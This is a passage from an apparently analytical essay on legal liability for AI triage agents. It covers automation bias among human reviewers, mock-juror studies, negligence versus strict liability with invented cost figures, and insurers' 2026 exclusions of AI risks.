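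Airports have a similar problem with baggage screeners, who rarely see a real weapon, so they add fake images of weapons to the screeners' displays. A clinic could likewise test its reviewer with recorded emergencies paired with wrong advice. It would then also know the reviewer's miss rate, which would be useful evidence if a patient sued.

Reviewers also accept more errors when correcting them takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to flag it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A clinic risks the same result if its nurse must fill in a form each time she overrules the agent but can approve its advice with one click.

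### Misses visible at a glance and misses that need the work redone

Whether a reviewer should have caught a miss depends on what she was shown. The man's crushing chest pain was obvious to anyone who heard the call. But if the agent wrote only "chest discomfort, appointment tomorrow" in its summary, the nurse would have had to play the recording to find out how urgent it was.

| Agent's mistake | What the reviewer sees | What it takes to catch it |
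| --- | --- | --- |
| Tells a man with crushing chest pain to wait | A summary with his own words | A glance |
| The same | A summary that says "chest discomfort" | Listening to the call |
| Cites a case that doesn't exist | The citation | A quick search |
| Pays an invoice with new bank details | The supplier's name and the amount | Comparing the details with earlier invoices |
| Misses an emergency with vague symptoms | The whole call | Repeating the triage, perhaps without success |

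Most of the hidden coding errors took more than a quick look to find. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they fixed the error, they also spent more of their time not typing, which suggests that they were reading and thinking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Reviewers therefore tend to be less careful with outputs that need more checking.

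The main cost of review is the reviewer's time. If a clinic handles 10,000 calls a year, glancing at each one for 2 minutes takes about 330 hours. Repeating the triage at 10 minutes a call takes about 1,670 hours. That is most of a full-time nurse's working year, so the clinic would still be paying for the nurse it had hoped to replace.

Having a reviewer glance at every call would cost about $20,000 a year at an invented wage of $60 an hour. The agent misses three textbook emergencies a year at a cost of $100,000 each, or $300,000 in total. Under the Hand formula, the review is worth its cost if it prevents just 1 in 15 of these losses. So a clinic could be negligent for having no reviewer, even though a reviewer would be far from reliable. The rule that sends textbook callers to a nurse would probably still be the better precaution, because she would speak to them before they got any advice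 and would know that each call might be serious.

The review also has to happen in time. A nurse who reads the day's calls at six in the evening can't help a man who had a heart attack at noon. Even if she carelessly overlooks his call, her mistake won't have caused his injury, and he would have to argue that the clinic should have had someone check sooner.

### How jurors judge the reviewer

If a case reaches an American jury, the reviewer may be judged partly by whether she agreed with the AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave each person one of four versions of a story. In each version, an AI system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of a chemotherapy drug, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a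 reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher score means less risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

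| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to provide standard care. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting it was about as safe for the doctor as rejecting it. That finding could help a nurse who approved the agent's odd advice that a patient with crushing chest pain wait until tomorrow. But jurors would probably be harder on her than on the doctor, because most laypeople know that crushing chest pain is an emergency and few know the normal dose of a cancer drug.

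Radiologists face a similar penalty for disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. That share rose to nearly three quarters when an AI had found the bleeding, and fell to half when the AI had missed it too.

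The triage reviewer is in the last of these positions, because the agent also missed the emergency. On these figures, the agent's mistake would protect her only a little. She would be better off if jurors learned how rarely the agent is wrong when it finds nothing. When Bernstein and colleagues gave participants that kind of error rate, only a third sided with the patient. The agent's good average performance might therefore help excuse the reviewer for trusting it, though it doesn't excuse the bad advice.

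The order of work also matters. In both versions of a follow-up with 282 people, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI again found the bleeding, the radiologist missed it, and the patient suffered the same injury. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 53% did so when the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it.

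These participants read short descriptions and did not hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. Their views may also be changing. Bernstein, quoted by Penn State, says people's perceptions of AI and their effect on human liability are "evolving quickly". Among American adults, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023.

### Proposals to change who answers for the check

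Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, objects to using a human reviewer to make up for a badly designed system. She thinks adding one often amounts to admitting "We aren't sure this works correctly". Reviewers usually don't know the range of decisions the system can make or how it can fail, so they can't challenge it knowledgeably. Their presence may also distract from the design choices that matter most and shield the developer from liability when somebody gets hurt.

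Tschider distinguishes this kind of passive supervision from real collaboration, where an expert such as a surgeon or pilot contributes a skill that the system needs. She would use legislation to shift liability from the people "in the loop" to those outside it, who design, test and manage the system.

Her argument is strong when applied to the triage agent's 15 textbook misses, a pattern no reviewer could have fixed. It is a weaker defence for the nurse, who can recognise a textbook heart attack without understanding the model.

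Htin would keep negligence law but spell out what oversight requires. The deployer would have to design the reviewer's job around human limits. For example, a judge might have to write down reasons before seeing a risk score from an algorithm. A triage nurse could likewise record how urgent she thinks a call is before seeing the agent's advice, and the system would alert her if the two differed. The deployer would also have to train her on the agent's failures and show her when the agent is uncertain and what information it relied on.

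Of these measures, asking for the nurse's own view first seems the most promising, and the mock jurors were also more lenient toward the radiologist who had read the scan without the AI. But this nearly repeats the triage, so doing it for every call would take a lot of nurses' time. Showing the AI's uncertainty may help less, since the chatbots in the psychiatric triage study were confident even when wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

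Htin would require developers to show that their systems are robust. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, Htin would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This presumption would help patients who can't find out what went wrong. But a developer could complete all the paperwork and still sell an agent that misses textbook heart attacks, so the standard would need to require testing on such cases.

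Developers and deployers would share a duty to monitor the system after release and report serious failures to a central database. Once a type of failure appeared there often enough, other firms could no longer call it unforeseeable. If each clinic sees a mistake three times a year, pooled reports could reveal the pattern much sooner than any one reviewer would.

Htin also argues that the burden of checking becomes practically infinite when an AI detects things people can't see, and Selbst shares this concern. That may apply to a tumour-detection tool, but the triage nurse's difficulty is mostly a lack of time and attention, which the clinic can do something about.

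### The case for holding the reviewer responsible

According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts still think that a professional who confirms an AI's suggestion is responsible for the final decision. A doctor who relies carelessly on a flawed recommendation is in the same position as one who misreads a test.

There are good reasons to hold reviewers responsible for missing an obvious error. Patients and courts rely on a professional's signature because it means somebody competent has looked. If lawyers could excuse invented cases by pointing to automation bias, courts would have little reason to trust the signature on a brief. Reviewers can also refuse to approve work they haven't had time to check, though a nurse with 40 calls to review may find that harder than a partner in a law firm.

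It is less clear that the threat of liability makes people more careful. Bonuses didn't help in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, but a small bonus is a much weaker incentive than the risk of losing a licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

A court could account for all this within ordinary negligence law by asking what a competent nurse would have noticed with the same screen and the same number of calls. If the summary quoted the man's words and the nurse had a couple of minutes to read it, she was probably careless to approve the advice. If it read "chest discomfort" and she had 20 seconds, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the summary and set the pace. Both could be at fault, since a nurse's carelessness doesn't excuse a clinic that gave her an impossible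 job.

A reviewer's carelessness can help a patient's legal claim, because the clinic is liable for her negligence even if it chose and tested the agent well. Even the man with the heavy arm would probably have a claim if a nurse had heard his call and still approved the agent's advice. This gives clinics a reason not to use a reviewer, unless courts are willing to treat the lack of one as negligent in itself.

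## What each standard would lead developers, deployers and users to do

The standard courts apply when compensating people after an accident also affects how much firms spend on preventing the next one. The referral rule, which sends callers with textbook symptoms to a nurse, is a good test because it is so cheap.

Suppose a group of clinics takes 50,000 calls a year, of which 1,000 are true emergencies. All the figures are invented. The referral rule would send 3,000 more calls a year to a nurse, at $20 each, and prevent 14 obvious misses. Each miss has a 10% chance of causing a $2 million loss, so it costs $200,000 on average, double the figure used so far. In the Hand formula,

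B = 3,000 × $20 = $60,000

P × L = 14 × 0.1 × $2 million = $2.8 million

Leaving the rule out would therefore be negligent, and the group could owe those patients up to $2.8 million. A group that wanted only to save money would add the rule. It would do the same under strict liability, because it would have to pay for the 14 misses however careful it had been. Even if successful claims recovered only 3% of the loss, the rule would save more than it cost.

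Liability would give the group no reason to add the rule under Diamantis's test, which compares the agent's miss rate with the combined rate for people and AI. The agent already passes because its 40 misses are below the combined rate of 54, so the group owes nothing for the 14 misses. The rule would cost $60,000 and would not reduce the compensation the group owes. The group might still add it to protect patients or its reputation.

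### How careful the agent is and how often it is used

Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something (their care level) and how much of it they do (their activity level). Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any court would call the detour negligent.

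The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence leaves victims with the cost of accidents that happen despite reasonable care, so a driver can ignore that cost when deciding how far to drive. Under strict liability he would have to pay for those accidents too, so he would take a longer, scenic route only if he valued the view more than the added risk to other people.

For the triage agent, the activity level is the number and type of calls it answers. Suppose the clinics could also use it on their children's line. Each year, this would save $600,000 in wages, but even with every reasonable precaution, the agent would miss 5 more emergencies than nurses do, causing $1 million in harm. If the clinics were liable only for failing to take reasonable precautions, they would use the agent even though the harm exceeds the savings by $400,000. Under strict liability, they would have to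 pay for the harm, so they would keep the nurses.

Weil, who helped design Rhode Island's first AI liability bill, thinks the same flaw stops courts from asking whether a developer should have released a system at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and releasing a dangerous model could be careless in the same way. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

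Ramakrishnan seems right about the decision to release a system, and a court might well find it careless to use the agent on the children's line. But courts are much less likely to ask whether a developer should have sold a reasonably safe agent to 400 clinics instead of 500, so Shavell's point still applies to the amount of use.

Strict liability can also lead to too little activity. With the referral rule, the agent misses 26 emergencies where nurses miss 60, so using it prevents $6.8 million of harm a year. Patients receive most of that benefit, but under strict liability the clinics or the developer would have to pay for all 26 misses. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because a court applying it can consider benefits to other people.

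### Making the manufacturer pay when everyone was careful

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a mixture of the two rules. If only the robot's operator was careless, the operator pays, and if only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. In their model,

expected accident losses = w × z × p × L ÷ r

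Here w and z measure how much the operator and the victim engage in the activity, p is the probability of an accident given how careful they are, and L is the loss. The manufacturer spends r on research, which reduces losses in every later use because a safer algorithm stays safer once developed.

Suppose that $1 million of research leaves $4 million of expected losses. The formula then implies that $2 million of research would leave $2 million of expected losses, and $4 million would leave $1 million. A manufacturer that has to pay for the accidents would spend $2 million on research, because that gives the lowest total cost, $4 million. Guerra and colleagues doubt that a court could get the same result by asking whether the research budget was reasonable, because manufacturers know far more than courts about what research costs and achieves.

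Under their rule, careful operators would use robots too much because they don't pay for the remaining accidents. The model solves this with a fee for each use that covers the manufacturer's expected liability. For the triage agent with the referral rule, 26 misses would cost $5.2 million a year, or $104 a call. If the developer made the agent safer, the fee would fall and the agent would be cheaper to use.

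The model covers only robots whose operators have some control, even if they do little more than maintain the robot and read its warnings. A clinic that can turn on the referral rule has barely enough control to qualify. The patient could hardly have been more careful, so the part of the model about the victim matters little here. It would matter more if a company lost money because its own bookkeeper ignored a payment agent's warning.

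### Developers that can't pay

A firm that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Under strict liability, the developer would consider only the $5 billion it could lose when choosing among three safety regimes.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total cost | Society's expected total cost |
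| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer would choose the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence standard gives the developer a significant incentive to do more, because a careful developer may avoid liability altogether.

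His figures only partly support that. If a court accepted the advanced regime as careful, the developer would choose it, paying $50 million instead of $60 million. But if the court required the comprehensive regime, complying would cost $200 million, and the developer would be better off with the basic regime and the risk of bankruptcy. A negligence standard therefore helps most when the court requires a precaution that the developer can justify financially.

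Many smaller harms can create the same problem as a catastrophe. If 500 clinics used the triage agent and it missed 1,500 textbook emergencies a year, the harm would be $300 million. A start-up with $20 million in assets would run out of money after 10 successful claims of $2 million each. Further misses would cost it nothing under any of the standards.

### Developers that would rather not know

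Liability can also discourage a developer from testing its product. A report that the agent misses heart attacks with textbook symptoms would help a patient prove causation, and could expose the developer to punitive damages if it did nothing about the problem.

Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would help. Evidence that the developer knew about the danger could still increase the damages, and evidence about causation would be even more useful to claimants because they would no longer have to prove fault. In his example, if a developer published its model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove that the attacker had used the model than if the developer had kept it on its own servers and logged its use. Under negligence, a court could at least find that publishing the model was careless.

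Developers have less incentive to skip easy, obvious tests. A developer that never tested its triage agent on crushing chest pain would look careless for that reason alone. The incentive to avoid evidence is probably stronger for rarer failures, where a developer can more easily argue that nobody would have expected it to test for them.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses giving companies immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity would make it safer for a developer to report what it finds, but the man with chest pain would get nothing unless the law also provided a no-fault compensation fund. Haykel treats such funds as a separate approach and wants more work on combining the two. Ramakrishnan would instead have government bodies or neutral experts check that developers investigate their risks properly.

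### Does a move to negligence speed up automation?

Abbott would replace strict liability with negligence for systems that are safer than people, partly to encourage firms to adopt them. We can compare the cost of a call answered by a nurse with the cost of one answered by the agent. We assume that the agent costs $2 a call to run, plus about $1 for referrals, that one in five of the less obvious misses is careless, and that every patient with a valid claim receives full compensation.

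| Who answers, and under which rule | Running cost per call | Compensation per call | Total per call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses, negligence | $20 | $52 | $72 |
| Agent, strict liability for every miss | $3 | $104 | $107 |
| Agent, judged like a nurse | $3 | $24 | $27 |

On these assumptions, Abbott is right. Clinics would keep using nurses if the standard were strict liability and switch to the agent if it were negligence. The switch would help patients by reducing missed emergencies from 60 to 26 per 1,000.

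But the result depends on how many patients with valid claims receive any compensation. If only one in ten does, a nurse's call costs about $25 and the agent's about $14 even under strict liability, so clinics would automate. On these figures, strict liability delays automation only if more than about a third of valid claims succeed, and that threshold rises as the agent becomes cheaper to run.

Abbott also starts from a stricter rule than many American courts apply. Where courts use the risk-utility test for design defects, developers already avoid liability for many of the less obvious misses, so Abbott's change would speed things up less there.

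Abbott accepts that negligence weakens the incentive to make a safe system even safer, but he thinks a weaker incentive can be worth accepting. For example, a manufacturer might be able to reduce accident risk by 1% by spending another $10,000 per vehicle. That would be worth it only if each vehicle would otherwise cause more than $1 million in accident losses, and the higher price might keep some buyers in more dangerous cars.

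### Would firms release "all and only" safer systems?

Diamantis argues that his combined-rate rule would lead firms to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer overall. The triage figures provide a counterexample to "all" and another to "only."

Suppose a new agent misses 57 of every 1,000 emergencies. It is safer than nurses, who miss 60, but its miss rate is above the combined rate of 54. Its developer would owe compensation for all 57 misses, or $11.4 million per 1,000 emergencies, and would probably not release it. The rule can therefore keep a system that is safer than nurses off the market.

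It can also allow a more dangerous agent to be used. If AI systems miss 25 on average and handle 30% of calls, the combined rate is 49.5. A clinic could then replace an agent that misses 25 with a cheaper one that misses 40, and nobody would owe damages for the 15 additional missed emergencies.

The threshold also gives developers a financial incentive to get below it but none to improve further. With the threshold at the combined rate of 54, a developer whose agent missed 60 could spend $60,000 on the referral rule to get down to 46 and avoid $12 million in compensation.

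Firms might aim for a margin of safety, because an agent with a true rate of 50 would score above 54 by chance in about a quarter of samples of 1,000 emergencies. The combined rate also falls as AI improves, so a developer that never improved its agent would eventually fail the standard. But if a developer dominates the market, releasing a much better agent could make its own older agents fail, which might give it a reason to hold the better one back.

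A firm may also find it cheaper to make its figures look better than to improve the agent. It could choose a convenient definition of the task, send difficult callers to nurses, or avoid finding out what happened to patients it told to wait. A regulator could prevent some of this by collecting the outcomes itself, but that would make the rule less simple.

### Stopping at the human standard

Once the agent catches everything a competent nurse would catch, a human standard gives the developer no further reason to improve it. Suppose $500,000 of training would prevent 5 more misses a year, all involving symptoms that a nurse could reasonably have overlooked. The training would prevent $1 million of harm but would not reduce the compensation the developer owes. The developer would pay for the training if it were also liable for its own negligence, or if it were strictly liable.

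Competition might encourage the developer to continue, but this incentive may be weak. Guerra and colleagues point out that operators who can avoid liability by being careful have no financial reason to pay more for a safer robot. The clinics might still pay for safer triage software to attract patients, though most patients don't compare triage software when choosing a clinic.

A human standard is therefore likely to slow improvement if it replaces all other claims, but to slow it much less if it is only a minimum.

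### Reviewers kept for show

Whether a clinic gains from keeping a reviewer it can blame depends on who employs her. If she is the clinic's nurse, the clinic must pay for her negligence, so blaming her doesn't save it any money. But Abbott notes that American businesses usually aren't liable for the negligence of independent contractors, although courts limit this rule. A clinic could therefore pay an outside company to approve the agent's advice and blame that company if something went wrong.

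The developer has a stronger reason to want a reviewer. If its contract requires the clinic to check every call, it can argue that the clinic should have caught the mistake, even though reviewers in experiments often miss such errors. Under the residual liability rule, the manufacturer pays only if the operator was careful, so Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to keep good records. They also count ignoring a robot's alerts as carelessness, so a developer could protect itself by sending more alerts than anybody could read.

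*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a related problem mathematically. A manufacturer decides how accurate to make an AI system that gives advice, and a user decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into her own judgement. If she knows how accurate the system is, making her fully liable works best, because she will pay less for an inaccurate system and the manufacturer therefore has a reason to improve it.

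Buyers who overestimate an agent's safety may not pay the developer more for improving it. Suppose clinics believe an agent misses 10 emergencies a year when it misses 40. They expect $2 million of harm instead of $8 million, and the developer can set its price accordingly. If the developer reduces the misses to 30 and the clinics still believe the figure is 10, it can't charge any more. If the developer were liable for half of the harm, the same improvement would save it $1 million.

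Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that shifting some liability to the manufacturer can bring the system's accuracy closer to the ideal. Under some conditions it also makes the user put in more effort, even though she bears less liability. But the user in their model both buys the system and checks its advice, while in a clinic a manager usually buys the software and a nurse checks its advice. A nurse who distrusts the agent can't demand a lower price for it. Nobody seems to have tested in practice whether blaming reviewers leads firms to keep them for show.

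### Evidence from doctors and manufacturers

The claims about AI mostly rest on theory, but researchers have studied how liability affects doctors. The economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared the treatment of elderly Americans with serious heart disease before and after states limited malpractice liability. They reported in 1996 that hospital spending fell by 5% to 9% after reforms that directly reduced liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits had led doctors to provide some care that did little good.

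A triage developer could do something similar by making its agent send far more callers to hospital. The agent would miss fewer emergencies, but the false alarms would burden hospitals and worry patients. The risk is greatest under rules that count misses but not false alarms, such as strict liability for every miss and the combined rate.

Doctors also seem to respond to whom the law compares them with. Some American states used to judge doctors by local custom and then switched to a national standard. In a 2013 study, the economist Michael Frakes found that the switch reduced the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests by 30% to 50%, with no associated change in patients' health. So changing whom professionals are compared with can change what they do without making anyone safer.

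The evidence on innovation is mixed. Galasso and Luo, in *Punishing Robots*, expect self-driving cars to shift lawsuits from drivers to manufacturers, and a similar shift in health care as robots assist with surgery and care. Manufacturers can face large payouts. General Motors, for example, paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over faulty ignition switches linked to 124 deaths, or about $20 million per death.

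In a separate study, the same two economists examined lawsuits over failed medical implants that reached the companies that had supplied the plastic. Some large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and patenting of new implants fell sharply. A developer of a general-purpose model could likewise ban its use in triage, which would leave clinics with fewer models to choose from. But the two economists also found that laws limiting doctors' liability were associated with fewer patents for medical devices, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment.

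In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball lists vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers as innovations that benefited from limits on liability, and warns that lawsuits could halt the software industry's dynamism. The vaccine example has some support, because Abbott cites research showing that a US compensation fund encouraged vaccine development by protecting manufacturers from liability. But people injured by vaccines could claim from the fund, so the example better supports replacing lawsuits with another source of compensation than simply limiting them.

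Lawsuits can also improve safety even when no court awards damages. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that claimants' lawyers have investigated defects and helped to start car recalls, and studies in which damage to companies' reputations deterred them more than the money they had to pay. This evidence favours rules that require claimants to investigate what the developer did. Claimants have less reason to investigate under strict liability, though the possibility of punitive damages still gives them some reason to do so.

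### What insurers are doing in 2026

If insurers based clinics' premiums on how often their agents missed warning signs, clinics would pay less for using safer agents. Similarly, Abbott expects insurance for self-driving cars to become cheaper as the cars become safer, perhaps with higher premiums for human drivers. But many American insurers are removing coverage for general AI risks.

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that most of the insurance industry relies on. From January 2026, its forms let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that one form excludes both bodily injury and property damage,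 and that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms.

LaPorte (2026), in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, writes that regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Insurers with approval may not add the exclusion to every policy, but Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, reports that insurers are rapidly adding sweeping exclusions when general liability, cyber, and errors-and-omissions policies come up for renewal. Errors-and-omissions policies cover mistakes in professional or technical work.

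Some exclusions go further than the standard forms. *The AI Coverage Gap*, a note by the law firm Lathrop GPM, describes "absolute" exclusions that remove all cover if the use or development of AI is involved. Fenwick, another law firm, says insurers sometimes offer explicit AI cover but more often exclude it. Older policies usually didn't mention AI, which left insurers and policyholders to argue about whether those policies covered it.

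The standard exclusion is optional, and Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) explains that other policies may still cover some AI losses. For example, cyber or property insurance might pay if a logistics system failed and interrupted a business. The clinic's malpractice insurance might cover the chest-pain call, depending on its wording. The developer may have a bigger gap in coverage if its general liability policy excludes generative AI and its errors-and-omissions policy, like many, excludes bodily injury.

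These accounts describe what insurers exclude but not what they charge for the AI risks they still cover, so it is hard to tell whether safer agents are cheaper to insure. An absolute exclusion applies however safe the agent is. The clinic would lose its cover whether its agent missed 40 emergencies or 4, and adding the referral rule wouldn't restore it. The clinic would also have a reason to return to its nurses, even though they miss more emergencies, because its insurer would still cover their mistakes.

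Abraham and Sharkey argue that the availability of insurance should help determine how much liability is reasonable. An insurer would probably find the human standard easier to price than the combined-rate rule, because insurers have long experience with claims against nurses. Under the combined-rate rule, a small change in the measured miss rate could make a developer liable for every miss at every clinic. Shared flaws are hard to insure under any rule, though, because one fault in a widely used agent can lead to hundreds of claims in the same year.

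Under a strict standard, uninsured firms may owe patients more than they can pay. A small uninsured clinic with $500,000 in assets could pay only a quarter of a $2 million loss. The man with chest pain could win his case under almost every standard and still bear most of the cost himself.
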